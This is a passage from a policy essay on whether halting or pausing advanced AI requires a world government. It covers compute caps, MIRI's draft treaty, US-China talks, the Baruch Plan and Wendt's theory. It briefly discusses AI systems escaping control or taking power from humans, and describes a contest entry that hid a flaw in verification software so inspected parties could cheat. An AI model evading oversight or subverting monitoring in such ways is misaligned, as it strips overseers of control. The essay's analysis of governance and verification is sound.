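P3 is false as a general claim about technology. Inspections, alliances and threats have kept most states from building nuclear weapons, two superpowers limited missile defence for 30 years, and separate national laws have so far prevented human cloning. None of this required anything close to a world government. P2 is better supported, because in nearly every lasting case something enforced the restraint, even if only a funder, a national court or a rival's ability to retaliate.

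No case refutes a narrower version of P3, which holds that only a world government could make the strongest states forgo a technology they believe to be both feasible and decisive. This is the version that matters if the United States and China come to see superintelligence that way. But the support for it is also thin. Great powers have faced very few such technologies, nuclear weapons are the only clear example, and one failure does not show that success is impossible. The nuclear case may also be a poor guide to superintelligence, because those powers did not believe in the 1940s that a bomb might turn against the country that built it.

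Lowering P3 from 80 to 50 percent in the earlier illustration reduces the premises' joint probability from 51 to 32 percent. The cases justify lowering P3 somewhat for a halt and more for a pause, since biologists managed a short pause with no enforcer.

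## How much international control a halt to AI would need

States have restrained some technologies without a world government, but AI may be harder to restrain than any of those. According to P3, nothing much weaker than a world government would work. To test this for AI, we need to know the weakest authority that could keep everyone from building a dangerous system, and how long that authority would have to last.

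### Between national laws and a world state

Many arrangements lie between today's institutions and a world state. Here are five, ordered by how much power they would take from national governments:

| Arrangement | Who enforces the limits | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel national laws | Each government, at home | A government that repeals its law |
| Agreement between the United States and China | Each power, by threatening to resume development | Secret work by either power, or a developer in a third country |
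| Wider treaty with verification | The members, through inspections and sanctions | A state outside the treaty, or a well-hidden project |
| International agency with inspectors | Permanent staff who look for violations, and members who punish them | A great power that expels the inspectors |
| World government with broad surveillance | One authority over states and individuals | Abuse or collapse of that authority |

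Parallel national laws are the easiest to start. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends "AI safety in parallel" to the United States and China because it considers binding, enforceable agreements "probably not possible right now". But parallel laws could produce a halt only if every government with capable developers wanted one anyway. Human cloning came close to meeting that condition because no country expected to gain much from it, but AI doesn't meet it today.

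An agreement between the two leading powers, the United States and China, would achieve more. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a halt, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused but did nothing about others, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If these estimates are right, the two governments could pause for up to two years by themselves, provided that each could tell whether the other was complying. P3 would then be false for a pause that short.

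A longer stop would have to include other countries. MIRI expects the United States and China to bring in nearly all of them by using their influence, offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions where offers fail. This is plausible for most states, though a nuclear power such as Russia could probably resist the pressure for a long time.

An international agency would add permanent inspectors who do not work for any one rival. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Assadi cites as an example of how little force such bodies have. The agency helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are seeking weapons. Only its members can impose harsher punishments.

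Assadi adds that if global organisations could ever enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government. If the term is used that way, P3 is almost true by definition, because any agency that could force a great power to close a data centre would count as a world government, even if it had no other powers. But P4 is then much less certain. People who doubt that a world government will form are usually thinking of an authority over armies, taxes and borders, and their doubts don't necessarily apply to a body that inspects computers. The argument is valid only if "world government" means the same thing in both premises.

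### Assadi's three conditions

The three conditions that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future are a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong advantage for defenders.

A world government could forbid practices that bring a competitive advantage, because it would have a monopoly on force, but it would also have to last. Assadi points out that a government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that the Earth can still support life.

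Strong multilateral coordination means rivals enforce an agreement among themselves. Assadi borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom about fishers in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s they limited licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place and moved over by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the good spots. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Assadi also cites governments' successful campaign to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

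Both examples had advantages that AI lacks. A fisher who found another boat in his place would know at once who had cheated, but an AI company cannot see what runs on a competitor's chips. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals at an acceptable cost, but there is no substitute for what AI developers hope to get from superintelligence. The examples refute the idea that only a government can solve such problems, but they don't show that the problem of halting AI can be solved.

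Assadi also describes ways to make promises more binding. States could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an agreement. More speculatively, rivals might jointly build machines that enforce a treaty automatically. A deposit would probably work better for a climate target than for superintelligence, since a government that expected superintelligence to let it dominate the world would not worry much about losing its money.

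The remaining condition, a strong defensive advantage, would let a society ignore its competitors. Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans, who kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time no farmers could reach them. A nuclear-armed state today might similarly be able to forgo advanced AI without risking conquest, as long as its rivals' AI could not disable its weapons. But those weapons would not reduce the risk of extinction if a rival built a system that escaped everyone's control.

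From these conditions Assadi derives a lower bound. If competition will shape the future whenever all three are absent, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who put these probabilities at 90, 50 and 80 percent would have to think an evolutionary future at least 36 percent likely, before allowing for the possibility that humanity goes extinct first. People who argue from competition in effect set the last two at 100 percent. Assadi sees no grounds for such confidence, but he isn't confident that coordination will succeed either. He thinks future technology could make it easier for states either to prove what they are doing or to deceive one another.

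### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The best-known case for much stronger control is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

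That condition has three features. States have a limited capacity to prevent crimes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is involved. And people have diverse motives, so a few would use almost any weapon.

Bostrom thinks the kind of control needed depends on who could cause the devastation. In one thought experiment, anybody can make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Laws that punish the bomber afterwards would be useless, so governments would have to watch everyone closely enough to intervene before an attack. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device that continuously records what they do. In another case, only states can use the technology, but each has a strong reason to strike before the others. Preventing this would take global governance strong enough to restrain the states, since watching private citizens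 wouldn't help.

The hypothesis implies a need for both intensive surveillance and global enforcement only if several assumptions hold. Development has to continue until it reaches the dangerous capability, which has to be both cheap enough for individuals and useful to states. Somebody has to be willing to use it, and defences against it have to be inadequate. Bostrom thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that the world isn't vulnerable in this way, though he doesn't claim to know that it is.

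AI could move from one of his cases to the other. At present only a few organisations can train the most capable systems, and they need enormous data centres. An authority restraining them would have to monitor those data centres and the companies that equip them. If people could one day build superintelligence on a home computer, preventing it would require something close to Bostrom's universal surveillance, and P3 would be hard to deny. The control that a halt requires therefore depends on how many actors could break it and how long it has to last.

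### The number of capable actors

Suppose that each actor able to build a dangerous system has a 95 percent chance of holding back for a given period, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each actor:

| Capable actors | Chance that all hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90 percent |
| 10 | 60 percent |
| 50 | 8 percent |

With 50 actors, each would have to be about 99.8 percent reliable for there to be a 90 percent chance that all of them hold back. Voluntary restraint might work between two powers, but it could hardly work among 50 without enforcement.

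Real decisions are not independent. If a frightening accident persuaded every government at once, the chance that all 50 hold back would be much higher than 8 percent. In a stag hunt, one actor's decision to go ahead would lead others to follow.

Time has a similar effect. If the 95 percent applies to one year, the chance that two powers both hold back for ten years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. An agreement that is likely to hold for one year can therefore be likely to fail within ten, unless inspections and penalties make each year's restraint more reliable.

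### How long a cap on compute would last

The number of capable actors also grows as AI becomes cheaper to build. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so developers need less compute (processing power) each year to reach the same capability.

Suppose an agreement caps training at a thousandth of the compute that a dangerous system now needs. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the margin lasts for ln(1000)/ln(*g*) years, after which developers could build the dangerous system without exceeding the cap. Nobody knows what *g* would be under an agreement, so the table tries several values. The last column shows what would happen if the cap were a millionth instead:

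| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap at a thousandth | Cap at a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |

Making the cap a thousand times stricter only doubles how long it lasts. Slowing the research that produces the gains can extend that time more. If limits on research reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the original cap would last about 17 years instead of 6.3. At a factor of 1.2, it would last about 38 years.

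A cap on training would slow some of this research, because scientists can't tell whether many ideas work until they test them on large models. But researchers could still study small models and use existing AI systems to help them. Developers would also have a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute, since those would be the only legal way to make progress.

Limits on research require a more intrusive authority than limits on chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but an algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics, and looking for it means questioning scientists and reading their work. Lengthening a halt by limiting research therefore moves the world somewhat closer to the surveillance in Bostrom's hypothesis.

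A pause of a few years avoids most of the problem, and seems to need only two determined governments and a way for them to check on each other. The cap at a thousandth would hold for two years at every rate in the table, even without limits on research, and only actors near the frontier today would matter. For a halt of 50 years, the authority would have to tighten its limits repeatedly, suppress research, and monitor a growing number of people who could break the limits. A permanent halt might eventually require something like a world government.

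### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft is the most detailed of the current proposals. Its goal is to postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which MIRI thinks could take decades. The draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) in total. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones.

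These limits are low enough that the agreement would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI systems. MIRI chose conservative numbers because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and a threshold that was too high could be disastrous. Governments could change the thresholds later.

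Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves half that speed, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the lower training threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 4,000 years. The chip limit therefore makes it impractical to carry out forbidden training runs on one small hidden cluster.

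Better algorithms would gradually undermine limits on training compute. If efficiency tripled every year, then after 4.2 years developers could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ operations with an unmonitored run of 10²². If efficiency rose 16-fold every year, this would take 1.7 years. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would weaken verification. It would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means.

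A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The coalition would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and could punish violators with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, it would disrupt the violator's project. MIRI's Aaron Scher says in a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that the possible measures include destroying infrastructure.

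These powers are large, but they do not amount to a world government. The council would have no general authority to make laws or collect taxes, and no one would have authority over its two main members. Each would rely on the inspectors, its own intelligence services, and its ability to resume development if the other cheated. The design resembles the missile defence treaty between the superpowers, except that the two main members would also pressure the rest of the world to comply.

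MIRI acknowledges that the proposal has serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, hurting financial markets and making some kinds of authoritarian abuse possible. MIRI believes the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist. Even the technical claim is unproven, because no one has tried to verify anything like it.

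### Checking chips and what they are doing

The simplest part of verification is finding large data centres. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each advanced chip uses about as much power as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much power as a small city, along with large transmission lines and cooling equipment with a distinctive heat signature. A cluster of 16 chips uses only about as much power as 16 homes, so inspectors could not find it by looking for these signs. They would depend more on records of who bought the chips.

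MIRI proposes to trace existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power use, intelligence work and short-notice inspections, and to track new ones from the factory. This is feasible because few companies can make the chips, but it may become less so if China builds an independent supply. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could legally buy because it wanted to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Verification would still be possible with a Chinese supply chain, but inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

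Scher concedes that learning what the chips are doing is harder. MIRI proposes starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access, and later building tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspecting whole laboratories instead of only their hardware. It argues that this could robustly enforce much finer limits on development, since the United States and China would know what research the other was doing. It suggests that the United States could begin by slowing down at home and offering China a reciprocal audit. But a rival with enough access to verify a laboratory's restraint could also learn its methods.

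Cryptography might reduce that difficulty. Assadi mentions techniques that could let a state prove one fact without disclosing anything else. But he also describes a 2015 programming contest that illustrates how verification tools can fail. Entrants had to write software that checked whether an object was a real nuclear warhead, while hiding a flaw that would let the inspected country cheat. The winning program seemed to work properly but would accept an object with very little nuclear material, so a country could pretend to dismantle a weapon and keep the real one. Two rivals who build a monitoring system together would have to look for tricks like this in every part of it.

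Verification does not have to be perfect if violations take a long time. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of discovering a secret project in any given month, a 12-month project will escape discovery about 7 percent of the time, and a three-month project about 51 percent of the time. An agreement is therefore easier to verify while developers are still far from building a dangerous system.

### Caps without a full treaty, and slower development

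Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would begin with national law. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, to keep systems from becoming too powerful or too fast. Governments would enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips, like those already in phones. Aguirre would also impose strict liability on developers of the most dangerous systems, those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but exempt developers of more limited tools.

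Aguirre thinks governments could start with oversight and liability immediately and negotiate international agreements later, as they did with nuclear weapons. Since a handful of companies control the specialised hardware, the countries where those companies operate could impose limits well beyond their borders without a global government. That control would last only as long as those countries agreed with each other and buyers had no other suppliers. Aguirre's caps on operation would also address a risk that training-only rules miss, since running many copies of an existing system quickly might be dangerous too.

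Other proposals would slow development instead of stopping it. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the extra time in the scenario goes to solving alignment and distributing the technology's power widely. Such a deal might be easier to accept than a halt because neither country would have to give up superintelligence for good. But it could be just as hard to verify, because inspectors would have to judge how fast a laboratory was progressing, not just whether it had exceeded a limit.

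Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year, argued for slowing AI development in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. He thinks that if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, the chance of AI systems taking control from humans would be roughly 50%. He expects the risk to be lower in practice but still exceptionally high, with much of it in the next three years. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most.

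His measures range from transparency and shared safety standards, which need no new international authority, to international coordination. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which makes his support for slowing down more notable, although he speaks only for himself. The plan's weakness is that if AI could take control within a year, as he fears, there may not be enough time to build the institutions a later stop would need.

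*on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, a post on the EA Forum, also supports "building the brakes" and finds the case for restraint in principle quite strong. It is fairly pessimistic about regulation both within and between countries, but less so about regulation within them. P2 and P3 would suggest this difference, though a government with authority over its own companies may still lack the will to use it.

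### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Seth Center, who led the American delegation, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that his side had taken the risks seriously, while the Chinese side had sought geopolitical advantage. The Chinese delegates might describe the talks differently. Center also said that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders speak about them somewhat more openly.

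After a two-year gap, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks on AI. American officials wanted a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate, according to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. On 8 September, US security agencies accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models. China called this normal industry practice. Chinese state media described Amodei's proposal to slow down as a ploy to delay China's AI. The suspicion had some basis, because he also wanted to tighten restrictions on China's access to computing power. China already has only an estimated one seventh of America's computing power.

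This imbalance would make any limit difficult to negotiate. Freezing each country's compute would preserve the American lead, while an equal cap on both countries, as in MIRI's draft, would erase most of it. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Beijing fears safety rules could become another means of containing its technology. It suggests that the two sides should instead aim to learn enough about each other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness.

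At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Before their next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). An alert channel reduces the danger of misunderstanding, and common tests could help the two countries define a limit if they ever wanted one, but neither restricts what anyone may build.

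The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This extends a 2024 understanding that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Both restrict the use of AI but not its development. The new agreement would also be very hard to check, because an outside observer cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

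In the same week, Trump told the other leaders at the summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", and said he would not allow anything to control or stifle superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days before Trump met Xi, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Their next meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

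The United States and China have so far moved only a little beyond parallel national action, and some American analysts want them to stay there. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports dialogue and voluntary norms but says the talks must never produce binding commitments or verifiable metrics, since the United States might restrain itself while China did not. This position seems inconsistent, because verifiable metrics would show whether China was reciprocating. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that both countries are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power, which is the reasoning behind P1.

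The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies a more practical obstacle. Many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier systems. In the United States, the process for testing models is still voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies compete to lead it. Each country needs an institution that can define a dangerous capability and speak for its government before the two can negotiate a limit. The Asia Society therefore expects a layered set of arrangements to emerge over at least one to two years, rather than a single arms control treaty. The Center for American Progress did not expect a treaty from the September dialogue either, but urged the two countries to share their concerns about losing control of AI models. Their interests are closest on this topic, because a system that escaped one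 country's control could harm both.

### The United Nations and the prospects for a treaty

United Nations efforts include more countries but have even less authority. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research, and the dialogue is a forum for governments. Neither can inspect a laboratory or stop a training run, and their mandate excludes military AI. China backs two UN initiatives, probably these, and has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

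The UN bodies could still be useful. Governments that disagree about the danger will not agree on a limit, and a trusted scientific assessment might bring their estimates closer together. In the two-power example, changing the perceived risk was enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But a panel cannot bring those estimates together if the strongest states ignore its findings.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the security company Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators and reported that they did not expect a treaty between the United States and China on the present course. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers also said that the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped does not yet exist.

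The two-thirds majority needed to ratify a treaty in the US Senate is an obstacle, but some kinds of agreement avoid it. In 1972 Congress approved a limit on American and Soviet missiles by ordinary majorities. Presidents can also make political commitments without a vote, although their successors can easily abandon them. Such commitments might be enough for a pause of a year or two but would be a poor basis for a halt meant to last decades.

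The Harris brothers do expect a deal eventually, because they think an AI incident will cause many deaths and that Trump and Xi will then negotiate directly. Jeremie Harris's example is a power grid failure that leaves 93 million people without electricity for a month and kills two million. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, likewise told Hindustan Times that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

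A disaster would change what governments believe about the danger, and it could persuade both sides at once. But it would not give them a way to check that the other side had stopped, which could take years to develop. It might also come too late, because the first serious accident could be one that nobody could contain. The Harris brothers therefore want the United States to prepare its enforcement tools now, before there is an agreement.

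## Why world government is thought impossible or dangerous

Even the boldest proposals for controlling AI stop well short of a world government, and P4 is the forecast that no such government will exist in time. People may agree with P4 because they think a world government cannot come about, or because they think it should not. Only the first reason bears directly on a forecast. Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, similarly divides the objection from national sovereignty into the claim that states should not hand power to a global body and the claim that they will not.

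The two doubts are in some tension, because anyone who warns of the dangers of world government must think it at least possible.

### Atomic bombs and the movement for one world

World government had its largest following in the years after August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb argued that other countries would soon have it and that no defence against it was likely, so national armies could no longer protect anyone. A group of them made this case in *One World or None*, published in March 1946. Albert Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to set up a world government and entrust it with the secret of the bomb. Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, led a committee of scholars that drafted a world constitution. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that the West should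 press the Soviet Union to join an international authority, even at the risk of war.

By 1949 the United World Federalists, the movement's main American organisation, had nearly 50,000 members. More than 90 members of the House of Representatives, including the future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution that would have made a world federation a fundamental aim of American foreign policy.

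The Soviet Union had no movement for world government. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, quotes Einstein telling the United Nations in 1947 that complete agreement on atomic energy was impossible "until there is a modification of the traditional concept of national sovereignty". Four leading Soviet scientists replied publicly that a world government would be a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies. American enthusiasm for world government faded after the Korean War began in 1950.

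### What the Baruch Plan would have controlled

The American government's proposal was narrower than a world government. In March 1946 it published a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, shaped much of the report. The Acheson-Lilienthal report called for an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, but governments and companies could do safer work, such as making isotopes for medicine, under licence.

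Acheson and Lilienthal's group did not believe that inspectors alone could police national atomic industries. A reactor that a government builds for power also produces plutonium, and an inspector cannot see what the government intends to do with it. The group wanted to let only the international Authority mine uranium, so that anyone else who mined it would be breaking the rules, whatever their intentions. It also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs, and perhaps a year's warning before it could use a bomb.

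Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Harry Truman chose to present the proposal to the United Nations, made it stricter. On 14 June 1946 he called for swift and certain punishment of violators, and said no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

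The Authority would have had far more power than today's International Atomic Energy Agency, but none over taxes, borders or ordinary armies. The Baruch Plan therefore tested whether great powers would accept a body strong enough to control one decisive technology, which is less than P4 describes.

### Why the plan failed

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would work out controls afterwards.

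Each side had good reason to refuse the order of steps the other proposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners and abandon its own project while the United States still had bombs. Even after disposing of those bombs, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs with no reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Soviet Union was in fact building them, under a crash programme that Stalin had ordered in August 1945.

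The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Acheson thought Baruch's demands about punishment and the veto were a mistake, but others doubt that Stalin would have accepted foreign inspectors on any terms.

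The failure supports P4 and suggests that great powers may also reject authorities much weaker than a world government. A country that is behind its rival will not readily accept a system that starts by keeping it behind. China has the same reason to resist a freeze on computing power.

Still, it was one negotiation between two powers in very unequal positions. In 1972, when their nuclear forces were roughly equal, they agreed to limit both missiles and missile defences. The plan also failed before anyone set up the Authority, so whether the Authority could work was never tested.

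Advocates of international control had much the same experience with aircraft. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews Waqar Zaidi's history of attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. In the 1930s and during the Second World War, British and American internationalists wanted an international air force that could stop aggressors. The founders of the United Nations settled for Article 43 of the UN Charter, in which member states promised to make agreements to provide national forces to the Security Council. Chesterman notes that no state has concluded such an agreement in almost 80 years.

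Coeckelbergh cites the same two technologies, aviation and nuclear energy, as proof that states can agree on global rules. They have agreed on some, but those rules came from the modest agencies that survived after the ambitious plans failed, and such agencies could not make a great power give up anything it badly wanted.

### The realist case

Realists, who explain states' behavior by their need for security in a world without a higher authority, would say that the Baruch Plan's fate was typical. A state that hands over its weapons must trust the world government, and whoever controls it later, with its survival. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the prospect of world government would be an invitation to prepare for world civil war. The more powerful the central authority, the more its members could gain by fighting for control of it.

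Friendly relations don't remove the risk of war. E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'* repeats the political scientist Dale Copeland's argument that even a state that seeks only security may fight simply because it is uncertain what other states will want in the future.

The members of the European Union trust one another more than most states do, and they have given up control over trade and, in many cases, their currency. Yet they have delegated least in defence. Alexander Wendt, a political scientist who believes that a world state is coming, concedes this in a 2015 talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*. He says that states seem less willing to surrender control over the use of force than any other part of their sovereignty.

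### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, starts from the realists' premise that there is no authority above states, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He defines a world state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence across the world. He thinks two forces are pushing states towards it.

One force is military competition. States that cannot rely on anyone else for protection try to build better weapons, their rivals copy them, and war becomes steadily more destructive. States could once protect their people by defending their borders, but this no longer works against nuclear missiles. The other force is the struggle for recognition, a term from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. People want others to accept them as equals with rights, both as individuals and as members of groups, and many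 will risk their lives for it. Wendt argues that any order that denies some people this recognition will eventually face resistance.

Together, he claims, these forces move the world through five stages:

1. **A system of states.** No state accepts another's right to exist. Either a conqueror builds an empire, whose subjects later rebel, or the rivals exhaust themselves and recognise each other.
2. **A society of states.** States respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. As weapons improve, these wars cost more, and citizens become less willing to die in them.
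3. **A world society.** States settle their disputes peacefully, but none has to help the victim if one of them turns aggressive.
4. **Collective security.** Every state defends every other, but any of them can still withdraw and rearm.
5. **A world state.** States can no longer withdraw, because a common authority has the sole right to decide when anyone may use force.

The world can skip stages or fall back, but Wendt thinks every stage before the last is unstable. The great powers are the main obstacle, since they have the least to gain from accepting a common authority. He expects them to change their minds as destructive weapons spread to smaller states and groups, and as smaller states band together to balance the great powers. Painful shared memories, perhaps of a regional nuclear war, would also make returning to the old system less attractive.

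Nuclear deterrence is the main difficulty for this account, and Wendt raises it himself. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed that a state fearing retaliation will not start a nuclear war unless it is suicidal. States may therefore prefer a permanent stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did during the Cold War. Wendt accepts that military technology alone cannot make a world state inevitable, so his case depends on the struggle for recognition, which would have to lead people to identify with humanity strongly enough to give up their nations' right to use force.

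Fiammenghi, another critic of Wendt's theory that a world state is inevitable, thinks it highly unlikely that all the states in a system ever share the same norms, and finds no historical evidence that they have. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to the word "inevitable". Wendt had become known for arguing that relations between states depend on what the states make of them, and Shannon complains that the new theory neglects human choice while also relying on it. If people have to choose each step toward a world state, they could also refuse, so the outcome is not inevitable.

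As evidence, Wendt points out that the world now has fewer than 200 states, down from an estimated 600,000 independent political units, mostly tribes, 5,000 years ago. But at that rate the number halves about every 430 years, so it would take another 3,300 years to get from 200 to one. The number of states has also risen since 1945. Wendt counts this in his favour as well, because colonies had to win recognition before they could freely join anything larger, but a theory that fits both a fall and a rise in the number of states is hard to test.

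Even if he is right, his theory does not contradict P4. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, whereas the dispute about AI concerns the next few years or decades. A country that built superintelligence first might be able to impose a world order much sooner, but that would not be "in time" in P4's sense.

The probability of P4 should therefore be higher than the 80 percent in the earlier illustration, at least if "world government" means a full world state. If P4 is 95 percent likely and P2 and P3 stay at 80 and 50 percent, the joint probability of the premises rises from 32 to 38 percent. Most of the remaining doubt is about P3. The figure for P4 would be lower if "world government" also covered a body with authority only over AI, though Chesterman sees no political appetite even for an AI agency as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Global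 Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, does not mention such an agency.

### Countries that want the technology

Even if a world government existed, it might decline to halt anything. Hughes was responding to Bill Joy, a computer scientist who proposed in 2000 that humanity give up dangerous work in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Hughes agrees with Joy that the dangers could be apocalyptic, but says that bans "cannot and will not be implemented" because states want the benefits and need to study dangerous technologies to defend themselves against those who cheat.

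Poorer countries have a further reason to refuse global governance, because it could deny them new technology. In negotiations over inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, developing countries insisted that the system also help them acquire biotechnology for peaceful purposes. This demand complicated the talks, as did American worries about trade secrets and biodefence research. Hughes claims more generally that nobody will support global governance that tries to deny developing countries the right to emerging technologies.

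This objection applies well to AI. Chesterman reports that a UN advisory body examined prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that seven rich countries were party to all of them, while more than 100 countries were party to none. He writes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing its benefits. If every person had an equal vote in a world government, people in developing countries would have a large majority, and they might well vote to speed up AI development.

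But a halt could be fairer than Hughes assumes. Countries that accepted a halt to frontier AI could get a share in the systems that already exist, just as states that give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power. This would be useful to countries that have barely begun to use those systems. Poorer countries also cannot build the most capable systems today, so their refusal would damage a ban's legitimacy before it reduced the ban's effectiveness.

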